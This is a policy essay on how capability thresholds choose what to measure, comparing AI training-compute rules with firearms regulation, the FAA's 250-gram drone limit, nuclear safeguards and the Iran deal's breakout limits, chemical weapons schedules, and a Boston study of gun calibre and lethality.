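# Choosing What to Measure in Capability Thresholds for AI: Class, Per-Unit Performance or Capacity

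## What a threshold can count

A capability threshold is a stated value or description at which a legal or voluntary control on a technology begins to apply. Whoever writes one has to decide what to count before picking a number. Firearms law shows the main options. A law can ban a kind of gun, or restrict the power of the round it fires or the number of rounds it holds.

Canada restricts firearms by class, per-unit performance and capacity. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Regulations Prescribing Certain Firearms and Other Weapons* (2020) prohibited the M16, AR-10, AR-15 and M4 designs by name, along with their variants, which are listed alphabetically and number more than 600 by the end of the letter N. According to a summary by CSCB, the Canadian customs brokers' society, the same amendment prohibited any firearm with a bore of 20 millimetres or more, or with a muzzle energy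 (the energy of the projectile as it leaves the barrel) above 10,000 joules. A witness in Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca (2022), counted nine families of named guns and these two physical categories. The consolidated text, the Minister of Justice's *Regulations Prescribing Certain Firearms and Other Weapons*, also prohibits certain cartridge magazines, which determine how many rounds a gun can fire before reloading.

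A threshold's unit is what it counts, and these rules use three units. A class is a category that a rule defines by kind, design features, use or owner, without measuring power. Per-unit performance is how much one item, such as a gun, chip or AI model, can do. Capacity is the total that a holder can use, measured as a number of items, a stock, or the work those items can do in a given time. A magazine limit measures capacity on a small scale, and a cap on how many guns one person may own would measure it on a larger scale.

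The choice of unit affects which guns a rule covers. An AR-15 in its usual calibre produces far less than 10,000 joules, so the energy rule alone would leave it legal. The energy rule does cover a single-shot .50-calibre rifle, which no magazine rule would restrict.

Computers and AI offer the same choice. In the table below, a cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job.

| Unit | Firearms | Computers | AI |
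|---|---|---|---|
| Class | A named design, such as the AR-15 | The supercomputer, as a kind of machine | A kind of model, a use, or a type of developer |
| Per-unit performance | Muzzle energy | Speed of one chip | What one model can do |
| Capacity | Rounds in the magazine | Combined speed of a cluster | Total computing power, or the number of copies running at once |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, sorts candidate measures for AI thresholds into properties of the developer, the cost of development, the model and its impact. These categories correspond fairly well to class, per-unit performance and capacity. A developer's headcount sorts companies into classes. Development cost and test results describe one model, so they are per-unit measures. The number of users shows how widely people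 rely on a model, so it is closest to capacity, though it fits only loosely.

### Terms for AI and computing

An AI product, unlike a gun, is not plainly one item. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two more sharply for today's neural networks. They define the model as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that arranges them, and the system as the model plus further parts, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

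The line between a model and the application built around it can determine who is held responsible for a harm. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the application rather than the underlying model, because parts of the application outside the model had elicited the material. For a threshold, the line also determines what gets tested. A model with access to a calculator can do better at mathematics than the same model without one, so a per-unit threshold has to specify which of the two it applies to.

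Developers train a model by exposing it to large amounts of data while a computer adjusts the model's parameters. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Both use computing resources, or "compute", usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

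FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of steps per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, show the conversion with one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the chip can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that speed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 1,000 of them for a year. (Real runs need more, since chips rarely work at full speed throughout.)

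Training compute is a total, but it belongs with the per-unit measures rather than with capacity, because it is an input that stands in for one model's performance. A developer might own ten times the chips that its largest model needed, and a threshold on training compute would not count the extra chips. Regulators use the figure because more training compute has tended to produce a more capable model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise describes the training-compute thresholds in EU and US rules as a proxy.

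Inference compute is harder to place because it can raise both per-unit performance and capacity. Using more of it on a single question raises per-unit performance by letting the system solve harder problems (known as inference-time scaling), while using it to run more copies at once raises capacity. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that every regime attaches duties to training and none to inference.

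Many of these rules target frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, but the term has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects definitions based on relative capability, capability combined with risk, and training compute, and adds that some people call the term hype. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed figure for parameters or compute. A definition relative to the best current model shifts as the field advances, while a compute figure changes only when someone revises it.

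A capability evaluation tests what a model can do with stated tools, effort and budget. The conditions are part of the result, as the calculator example shows.

### Triggers, limits and proxies

Some thresholds are triggers, which start duties such as testing or reporting. Others are limits, which nobody may cross, or only with a licence. Bommasani and colleagues give an example of each from outside AI. The EU's Digital Services Act puts greater scrutiny on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it doesn't forbid platforms to grow that large. US law, in contrast, forbids manufacturers to sell children's products whose accessible parts contain more than 100 parts per million of lead.

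Most of the best-known AI thresholds trigger further requirements. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings duties to notify and test. Company policies often work the same way but use a different unit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which defined a capability threshold as a level of ability at which the company would need stronger safeguards.

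A single regime can combine a limit on one measure with a trigger on another. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an international agreement under which states would prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute, which is a per-unit limit. They would also move every cluster above a certain size into a monitored data centre, which is a capacity trigger. The cluster rule is meant to make the training rule enforceable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, state the general principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement has to be under control.

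Most of these thresholds count a proxy for harm, an easily measured quantity that regulators use in its place. Some proxies, such as lead content, are closely linked to the harm, but training compute is linked less directly. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on training or test data), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, and the imperfections accumulate. If, for illustration, each link were linear with a correlation of 0.9 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, and compute would account for only about half of the variation in risk.

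Brundage and colleagues note that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies concerned. They think this is partly why regulators set thresholds on computing power, revenue and spending more often than on capability itself.

### Two kinds of error

A threshold on a proxy will make mistakes, and they come in two kinds.

| | Harmful item | Harmless item |
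|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Correct control | Over-inclusion |
| Not controlled | Under-inclusion | Correct omission |

The drafters of Canada's firearms regulation added wording to limit both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. The regulation prohibits two Benelli shotgun designs and all their variants, but limits over-inclusion by exempting 15 named versions, including a "Sporting Special" and a "Turkey". The phrase "any variant or modified version", which recurs through the schedule, limits under-inclusion by covering slightly different guns that a maker brings out later.

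How readily a threshold should miss harmful models or cover harmless ones depends on what the rule does to the people it covers. In an invented case, ten of 100 AI models could cause serious harm. A low threshold covers eight of the ten and 22 harmless models, while a high threshold covers five of the ten and five harmless models. Suppose each harmful model left uncovered does society 50 units of harm, and covered models do none. If the rule is a trigger that puts a paperwork burden of 1 unit on each harmless model it covers, the total is 22 + 100 = 122 units for the low threshold and 5 + 250 = 255 for the high one, so the low threshold is better. If the rule is a ban that puts a burden of 20 units on each, the totals are 440 + 100 = 540 and 100 + 250 = 350, so the high threshold is better.

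Heim and Koessler reach the same conclusion in general terms. They argue that, other things equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, and cruder proxies should lead only to less burdensome and less definitive requirements. They would therefore use training compute as an initial filter to find models worth examining more closely, then use capability evaluations and risk assessments to decide what safeguards those models need.

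Moving the number up or down, as in the example, reduces one error but increases the other. A unit that tracks the harm more closely can reduce both, which is the main reason to settle the unit before debating the number.

### Six questions to ask of a unit

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to regulators, and Bommasani and colleagues add practical considerations, such as when a quantity first becomes measurable. Their points can be restated as six questions that apply to guns and chips as well as models.

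1. Does the unit track the harm? Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the aim of the rule. If the aim is to spare startups, staff numbers or revenue may do. If it is to prevent misuse of a dangerous skill, the rule should count test results for that skill. A rule about disruption from mass adoption should count something like users.

2. Can a regulator measure it before the harm occurs? Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because they need the figure for their budgets. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A regulator who learns after release that a model is in scope can hardly require particular practices in its training.

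3. Can outsiders verify it? A laboratory can test a toy for lead without the maker's help. For training compute, Heim and Koessler point out that the companies renting out the chips could check usage without seeing a developer's secrets. In practice, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US (under an order since revoked) and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning: when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

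4. Can people substitute something else? Substitution is a shift by users or makers from the controlled variable to an uncontrolled one that does the same work. Heim and Koessler think training compute holds up fairly well here, since a developer who cuts it while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model. A score on one particular test is easier to adjust without losing much real ability. *Beyond Training* is less reassuring about compute, and reports several ways to reach frontier capability below a training threshold, among them fine-tuning (further training) of a smaller existing model and heavier spending on inference.

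5. Does it keep its meaning over time? *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the growth in training compute for leading systems at a factor of 350 million over 13 years, while the figure in the EU law is static. Better algorithms also get more capability out of the same compute. And the activity behind the number can change: Brundage and colleagues observe that early rules looked to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and that later-stage training and inference have since grown in relative importance.

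6. What does it cost the people it covers by mistake? A compute threshold has some built-in protection for small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $7 million. But they also cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. If that pace held for ten years, the same run would cost about $260,000, and the threshold would reach university groups and small firms. Some of those might then abandon a harmless product: Brundage and colleagues expect that startups unable to manage even a light audit might choose not to launch.

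## Calculating a threshold from a model of the harm

A regulator can sometimes work out a threshold by arithmetic. The first task is to write down how the technology leads to harm and put a number on each step. This simple decomposition is an illustration:

expected harm = number of holders × attempts per holder × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 people have a device and each makes 0.02 attempts a year, on average, to cause harm with it, for a total of 20 attempts a year. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each success does 50 units of damage, the expected harm is 100 units a year. For accidents, the same calculation uses hours of ordinary use instead of attempts.

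A rule on class mostly reduces the number of holders, or the number of attempts if the class is a kind of use. A rule on per-unit performance reduces the damage from each successful attempt and often the chance of success. A rule on capacity limits how many attempts each holder can make. If causing the harm requires a minimum amount of something, as building a nuclear bomb does, a capacity rule can also bring the chance of success close to zero.

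Halving any of the four terms halves the total, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer one unit over another. But the terms affect one another. The people who give up a banned device may be the ones least likely to misuse it, so most of the attempts would remain even if the number of holders were halved. Someone with a weaker device may also try more often, since AI systems can repeat an attempt very easily. The regulator therefore also has to estimate how much a rule would change the term it targets.

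### The 250-gram drone

In late 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked 25 companies and associations, including drone makers, retailers and pilots' groups, to recommend which drones owners should have to register. This group, the FAA Registration Task Force, recommended exempting drones of 250 grams or less, and its *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) sets out the whole calculation behind that threshold.

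The task force modelled a single accident, in which a drone fails in flight, falls and hits someone on the ground. Citing a 2012 report by MITRE, a US research organisation, it first assumed that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30 percent chance of killing a person it hits on the head.

The next step converts that energy into a weight. A falling drone speeds up until air resistance equals its weight, and from then on it falls at a constant terminal velocity. If m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, ρ the density of air, S the area facing the airflow, C the drag coefficient (how strongly the shape resists the air) and V the velocity, then at that point:

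mg = ½ρSCV²

The kinetic energy is ½mV², so substituting for V² gives:

E = m²g ÷ (ρSC), and therefore m = √(EρSC ÷ g)

The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres (10 by 20 centimetres), a drag coefficient of 0.3 and an air density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. With E at 80 joules and g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the mass comes to √(80 × 1.225 × 0.02 × 0.3 ÷ 9.81), or 0.245 kilograms. A drone of that mass would hit the ground at about 57 miles per hour. The task force gave the result as 250 grams.

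Air resistance has a large effect on this figure. In a vacuum, an object dropped from 500 feet would hit the ground at 54.6 metres per second, and at that speed it would need a mass of only 54 grams to carry 80 joules.

The task force then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone:

deaths per flight hour = drone area × people per square metre × share of people exposed × chance that a hit kills ÷ hours between failures

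It assumed a failure every 100 hours, a dense city with 10,000 people per square mile (about 0.0039 per square metre), and one person in five outdoors and exposed. This gives 0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour, which is about one death in 21 million flight hours.

For comparison, the task force put the acceptable risk in commercial air transport at around 1 × 10⁻⁹ and the actual risk in general aviation (mostly private and light aircraft) at around 5 × 10⁻⁵. It judged a figure between the two reasonably acceptable. The weight limit follows from the 80 joules, not from either benchmark, and the task force used the death rate as a check afterwards.

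If the task force had worked backward from general aviation's fatality rate, it would have had little reason to set a weight threshold. Even if every hit were fatal, its formula would give 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, some 300 times below that rate. Some members asked why drones should have to be safer than general aviation. But a stricter standard of 10⁻⁸, which some analysts use for bystanders on the ground, would rule out even the 250-gram drone. The acceptable level of risk can't be derived from physics, and here the choice of level affects the result more than any of the physical inputs.

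The FAA adopted the threshold of 0.55 pounds in its interim final rule of December 2015. The FAA explained in the rule that it counts total takeoff weight, including anything the drone carries, because a heavier aircraft can do more damage when it crashes. Event 38 Unmanned Systems wanted the FAA to define small drones by a combination of weight and speed instead of the existing 55-pound ceiling, but the FAA kept the ceiling because Congress had written it into law. Energy at impact tracks injury more closely than weight does, but it depends on how the drone falls, whereas an owner can check a drone's weight on a kitchen scale.

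### How far the line moves

The main published criticism of the 250-gram figure came from the drone maker DJI, which had a seat on the task force and an obvious interest in a higher limit. *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category* (Stockwell and Schulman, 2016), written by two DJI employees, kept the task force's method but changed its inputs.

They first changed the drag coefficient from 0.3 to 1. They point out that 0.3 is about right for a sports car, while a cube has a coefficient of about 1, and a quadcopter with its arms and propellers spread is closer to the cube. This change alone raises the limit from 245 to 447 grams. The limit less than doubles, though the coefficient more than triples, because the limit depends on the square root of the coefficient.

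The table applies the formula to their changes one after another, with each row keeping the changes above it.

| Assumption | Weight limit |
|---|---|
| Task force's inputs | 245 g |
| Drag coefficient of 1 instead of 0.3 | 447 g |
| Area of 0.03 m² instead of 0.02 m² | 547 g |
| Only a third of the energy reaches the person | 948 g |
| 200 joules acceptable instead of 80 | 1.5 kg |

Stockwell and Schulman's own figures for the last two rows are higher, at 1.1 and 2.2 kilograms, which correspond to larger drones of roughly 0.04 and 0.065 square metres. They recommend a limit of 2.2 kilograms. The change to drag seems well founded, but the one-third figure rests on what they call preliminary research, so their recommended limit also depends on a weakly supported input.

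Stockwell and Schulman's most damaging finding concerns the 80 joules. They traced the curve that links energy to death from the MITRE report, through a British paper on debris from explosions and two sets of US military safety documents, to a 1968 study of casualties in a nuclear war. Its researchers had data on objects lighter than 10 grams and extrapolated to objects of up to about 50 kilograms. They also assumed that medical care would have collapsed, so they gave even superficial wounds a 10 percent death rate. None of the later documents had tested the curve.

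Police projectiles provide a rough check on the curve. A beanbag round carries about 162 joules, and the curve predicts that 80 percent of hits at that energy are fatal. For two other common rounds, it predicts 90 and 95 percent. US records of almost 1,000 such projectiles fired between 1985 and 2000 show 782 injuries and eight deaths, or about 1 percent. The comparison doesn't give the right figure for a falling drone, because these rounds are designed not to kill and the task force's 30 percent was for a blow to the head. But it does make the curve hard to defend as a general guide to impacts.

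Some simplifications in the calculation overstated the danger of drones, but at least one understated it. The area of the person cancels out of the task force's formula, which reduces a person to a point. If any overlap between the drone and a head of 15 by 20 centimetres counts as a hit, the area in which a drone can strike someone grows from 0.02 to 0.1 square metres, and the calculated death rate rises fivefold.

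Other inputs affect the death rate much more than the drone's weight does. Stockwell and Schulman combined plausible extremes for every term and got results from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻² deaths per hour. The low end resembles an experienced pilot flying in an empty park, and the high end resembles a novice flying over a crowded beach. The chance that a hit kills accounts for only two of the eleven orders of magnitude in this range. They conclude that the risk depends mostly on pilot skill and the number of people below, which a weight limit doesn't change.

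The accident record couldn't settle the matter in 2016. Stockwell and Schulman knew of no deaths caused by small consumer drones in what they estimated to be tens of millions of flight hours. At the task force's rate, 20 million hours would produce 0.94 deaths on average, with a 39 percent chance of none. Firearms, by contrast, cause enough recorded deaths to test the unit statistically.

The task force had warned that its figure was rough. It met for only three days, which some members thought was too little time to examine the assumptions. Some thought the limit was too low because it covered toys, while others wanted no exemption at all. They accepted the limit as part of a package with free online registration and one registration number per owner, and all agreed that the FAA shouldn't use the limit for operating restrictions unless safety concerns required that.

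A cautious threshold does little harm when it only requires people to fill in a form at no charge. But according to Stockwell and Schulman, by the end of 2016 the 250-gram threshold had appeared in a draft EU regulation and in news reports of Canadian and Russian rules, some of which imposed much heavier burdens. As with the invented models in the previous section, a number that suits a light duty can be a poor choice for a strict limit, so anyone who borrows one has to redo the calculation for the new duty.

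### Fissile material: amount and enrichment

Nuclear safeguards deal with a better-understood path to harm. A bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, traces the possible routes to these materials through acquisition path analysis. In one path in its *Safeguards Glossary*, a state diverts used reactor fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium and turns it into metal at a hidden site. The analysis deliberately makes no judgement about whether the state intends to follow such a path. In terms of the decomposition, the agency assesses whether an attempt could succeed and leaves out the number of attempts.

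Its main quantity, the "significant quantity", measures capacity. It is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium.

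Enrichment, the share of uranium-235, is a per-unit measure because it describes how useful each kilogram is. The agency treats uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched. It also estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to make metal bomb parts from plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months if the same materials are in used fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent. The quantity helps determine how much material inspectors have to account for, and the conversion time helps determine how soon they have to notice a loss.

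The 20 percent enrichment threshold creates a sharper divide than the physics supports. One significant quantity is 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment but 377 kilograms at 19.9 percent, although the less enriched material is hardly further from being usable in a bomb.

The amounts also depend partly on budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to the common reading of the figure as the minimum for a bomb. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically short of money. He accepts that the present values may leave a gap and wants the agency to keep reviewing the risk.

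### Why the Iran deal limited four things

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, used several limits to control one calculated quantity, the breakout time. This is the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It was two to three months in 2013, according to a Congressional Research Service report, and the deal raised it to a year.

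Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the lighter uranium-235. The deal's *Annex I*, as published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, limited enrichment to 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. It capped the enrichment level at 3.67 percent for 15 years. It also capped the stockpile at 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, which contains 202 kilograms of uranium. Centrifuge type and enrichment level are per-unit measures, while the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile measure capacity.

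The breakout time depends on all four. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) describes it as a function of enrichment capacity and of the mass and uranium-235 content of the stockpile. The enrichment level matters more than the percentages suggest, because most of the work comes early. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 3.67 percent, a plant has to remove about 800 of the others. It then removes about 155 more to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent.

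Engineers measure the effort in separative work units, using a standard formula. For uranium with a fraction x of uranium-235, let V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). The work is the mass of the product times its V, plus the mass of the waste times its V, minus the mass of the feed times its V. If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, making 25 kilograms at 90 percent from natural uranium takes about 4,820 units. Starting with 202 kilograms already enriched to 3.67 percent saves about 940 units.

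The next table shows the remaining work divided by what the machines can do in a year. It assumes that each IR-1 does 0.8 units a year, a round figure that reproduces the one-year estimate, and that the plant runs ideally, with no time lost to setup. Each row after the first relaxes one limit and keeps the others.

| Limits in place | Time to produce 25 kg at 90 percent |
|---|---|
| All four | 11.5 months |
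| Twice as many IR-1 machines | 5.8 months |
| Same number of machines, each five times as productive | 2.3 months |
| Unlimited stockpile at 3.67 percent | 5.1 months |
| 202 kg stockpile at 20 percent | 1.4 months |
| 202 kg stockpile at 60 percent | About 10 days |

No single limit would have held the breakout time at a year. If the deal had capped only the number of centrifuges, Iran could have installed better ones. With a cap on only the stockpile, Iran could have built a plant large enough to enrich natural uranium to weapons grade quickly. With a cap on only the enrichment level, it could have built up a large stock at 3.67 percent, which would already have taken most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

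The negotiators therefore had to restrict better centrifuges as well as count the old ones. *Annex I* required Iran to put the more advanced IR-2m machines in monitored storage and allowed only small tests of later types. In some of those tests, Iran had to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together so it could study the machines without gaining enriched uranium.

This joint limit worked only while all its parts were in force. The limit on IR-1 numbers expired five years before the caps on enrichment level and stockpile. The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that Iran could build and store advanced centrifuges from year eight, which would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the first period ended. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the restrictions hold the breakout time at a year only until about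 2026.

The deal broke down sooner. The United States left in 2018, and the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts that Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By May 2025 US military intelligence put the breakout time at probably less than a week. US officials had also concluded that a return to the old limits would not restore the full year of breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Inspectors can't remove that experience, although they can count and store the centrifuges themselves.

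### What the calculation needs

Calculating a threshold this way requires measured physical processes and few possible sequences of events leading to harm. The fall of a drone meets the first condition, although the injury it causes is much less certain. The second condition is harder to meet, because the calculation covers only the sequences that the modellers include.

The drone task force left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them, and members from the manned-aviation groups objected. Other members pointed to 25 years of bird-strike records, in which small and medium birds very rarely cause fatal crashes despite their enormous numbers. The records suggest that the omitted risk may be small, but birds are an imperfect comparison because they lack a drone's rigid motor and battery.

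The one-year figure for Iran assumed that it would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Officials replied that inspectors and intelligence agencies could detect an attempt by either route, so the figure's value depends on that detection. Breakout time also omits the time needed to build the weapon. In 2015 US intelligence thought this would take a year, but that Iran could do it while producing the uranium. US negotiators never treated breakout as a full measure of danger, and one official called it "a useful metric to help quantify" their goals.

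Plutonium is another route to a bomb. The deal restricted it largely by class, banning Iran for 15 years from extracting plutonium from used fuel. The deal was no longer in force when *Missing from US-Iran talks* (2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a new agreement limited to enrichment would leave this route open. The article estimated that the 210 tons of used fuel at Iran's Bushehr power station contain enough plutonium for more than 200 bombs, and called for more inspections and regular removal of the fuel.

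*Beyond alarmism* (2026), a reply in the same journal, objected that Iran has no industrial plant to extract the plutonium, and that even small-scale extraction is difficult, dangerous and hard to hide. The first article measures the stock of material, whereas the reply measures the capacity to process it. The IAEA's estimate of one to three months for plutonium in used fuel can't be used to settle the disagreement, because it assumes that the necessary plants already exist. If Iran lacks them, the stock overstates the immediate danger. But the threat would be much nearer if Iran had a plant, so removing the fuel would still be worthwhile.

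Chemical weapons have too many possible ingredients for a single calculated quantity to cover them all. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead sets thresholds by both class and quantity. It sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them. Schedule 1 includes sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Governments must declare plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals above a threshold that ranges from one kilogram to one tonne a year, depending on the substance. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that industry now uses to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and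 inspections become possible above 200 tonnes.

The figure for Schedule 1 is a limit, and the others are triggers. Toxicity alone couldn't explain these figures, since one tonne of sarin is enough to kill a great many people. They also allow for the amounts that laboratories and factories use lawfully. Because no list can be complete, the convention bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, in any amount and whether or not it is on a schedule.

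## Testing the choice against recorded harm from firearms

Firearms, unlike small drones, have a long record of harm. *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), from the US research organisation RAND, puts deaths from gun injuries in the United States at more than 45,000 a year, just over half of them suicides. Researchers can therefore check whether the quantity a gun law counts is associated with more deaths.

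The harm from a shooting depends on how many people the attacker hits and how likely each of them is to die. The power of the gun should mainly affect the chance of death, and magazine size should mainly affect the number of people hit. A ban on a class of gun might affect both or neither, depending on what the guns in the class have in common.

### Class: the 1994 federal ban

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic "assault weapons" for ten years. A semiautomatic gun loads the next round by itself but needs a separate pull of the trigger for each shot. Most pistols work this way, so Congress needed a narrower criterion for the guns it wanted to ban.

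It named some models and added a test based on features. *Public Mass Shootings* (Lundberg, Fox and colleagues, 2024) says the test covered firearms with a detachable magazine and at least two of five features: a telescoping stock, a conspicuously protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor and a grenade launcher. Semiautomatic pistols and shotguns had their own lists.

A pistol grip may make a rifle easier to control, and a flash suppressor hides the flash at the muzzle. But none of the five features changes the energy of the bullet or the number of rounds in the magazine, so makers could comply without reducing either. A rifle with a pistol grip, a flash suppressor and a bayonet mount has three of the features. If the maker leaves off the suppressor and the mount, the rifle has only one and is legal, although it fires the same cartridge at the same rate from the same magazine.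 Manufacturers sold AR-15-type rifles in roughly this form during the ban.

Some later laws made this harder. Under Connecticut's current ban, a semiautomatic rifle with a detachable magazine needs only one further feature to be covered, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*. But The Trace (2019), a news organisation that covers gun violence, reported that makers could easily get around the design requirements in later state bans.

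The federal law also let people keep the banned guns they already owned, which gave buyers a reason to buy before it took effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Impact of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999) found that the ban set off speculative price rises. The second edition of RAND's review of gun policy research, described in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), found limited evidence that sales and prices rise before such a ban takes effect.

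Redesign and stockpiling weakened the ban, which also didn't target the guns that do most of the harm. The Trace cites a 2004 government-funded study that found assault weapons were used in at most 8 percent of violent gun crime before the ban. Even if the ban had removed all of these guns and nobody had switched to another, it could have prevented at most that 8 percent.

Some definitions of the class also depend on capacity. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, bans semiautomatic rifles that can accept a large magazine and have at least one listed feature. In *Brief of Professor Gary Kleck and FPC Action Foundation as Amici Curiae*, the criminologist Gary Kleck objects that this wording does not distinguish one AR-15 from another. The magazine slot is the same size on nearly all of them and takes a 10-round or a 30-round magazine equally well. Kleck filed the brief with a gun-rights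 group, but his point about the design is sound. If the concern is the number of rounds, a rule on magazines addresses it directly.

### Per-unit performance: calibre in Boston

It is hard to test whether more powerful guns kill more people, because people choose their guns. If those most determined to kill choose more powerful guns, those guns will be associated with more deaths even if the gun itself makes no difference. An experiment that assigned guns at random could settle this, but nobody can run one.

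Braga and Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, looked instead for a natural experiment, a situation in which ordinary circumstances assign something almost at random. They followed a 1972 study by Franklin Zimring, with better data. From Boston police files on criminal shootings between 2010 and 2014, they took almost all of the 221 killings and a random sample of 300 of the 1,012 cases in which the victim survived. After a few exclusions, they had 367 cases in which the police knew the calibre, of which 183 were fatal.

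Calibre is roughly the width of the bullet. Braga and Cook classified .22, .25 and .32 as small, .38, .380 and 9 mm as medium, and .357 Magnum, .40, .45 and a few others as large. The groups reflect power as well as width, since a .357 Magnum fires a bullet as wide as a .38 does, but with much more energy.

If determined killers preferred large calibres, shootings with large calibres should also show other signs of determination, such as more shots, more wounds, and wounds to the head or chest. Braga and Cook tested whether these signs, the victim's age, sex, race and criminal record, the motive, or an indoor location predicted the calibre. None was a statistically significant predictor.

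The signs they used were related to whether victims died. Fatal shootings involved 6.1 shots on average and nonfatal ones 4.4, and 65 percent of those who died had more than one wound, compared with 27 percent of survivors. Since calibre varied independently of these signs, Braga and Cook treated it as if it had been assigned at random and attributed the difference in deaths between calibres to the gun.

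The odds that a person who was shot died were 2.25 times as high with medium calibres as with small ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.37 to 3.70), and 4.54 times as high with large calibres as with small ones (2.37 to 8.70). Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so these ratios are larger than the increase in the chance of dying. If one in ten people shot with a small calibre died, the ratios would imply two in ten for medium calibres and about one in three for large ones.

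Braga and Cook then used their model to estimate each victim's chance of dying if every gun had been small. The average chance fell from 0.499 to 0.302, which they translate into 39.5 percent fewer gun homicides. (Both averages are far above the real death rate, because the sample includes nearly all the deaths but only some of the survivors.)

The raw counts allow a rough check on the model. They give weaker odds ratios, of about 1.5 and 3.0. The gap is slightly awkward, because adjusting for other factors shouldn't change the ratios much if calibre is unrelated to them. But if the survivors are scaled up to their full number, the raw counts still imply a fall of about a third, so the finding doesn't depend heavily on the model, although the exact figure does.

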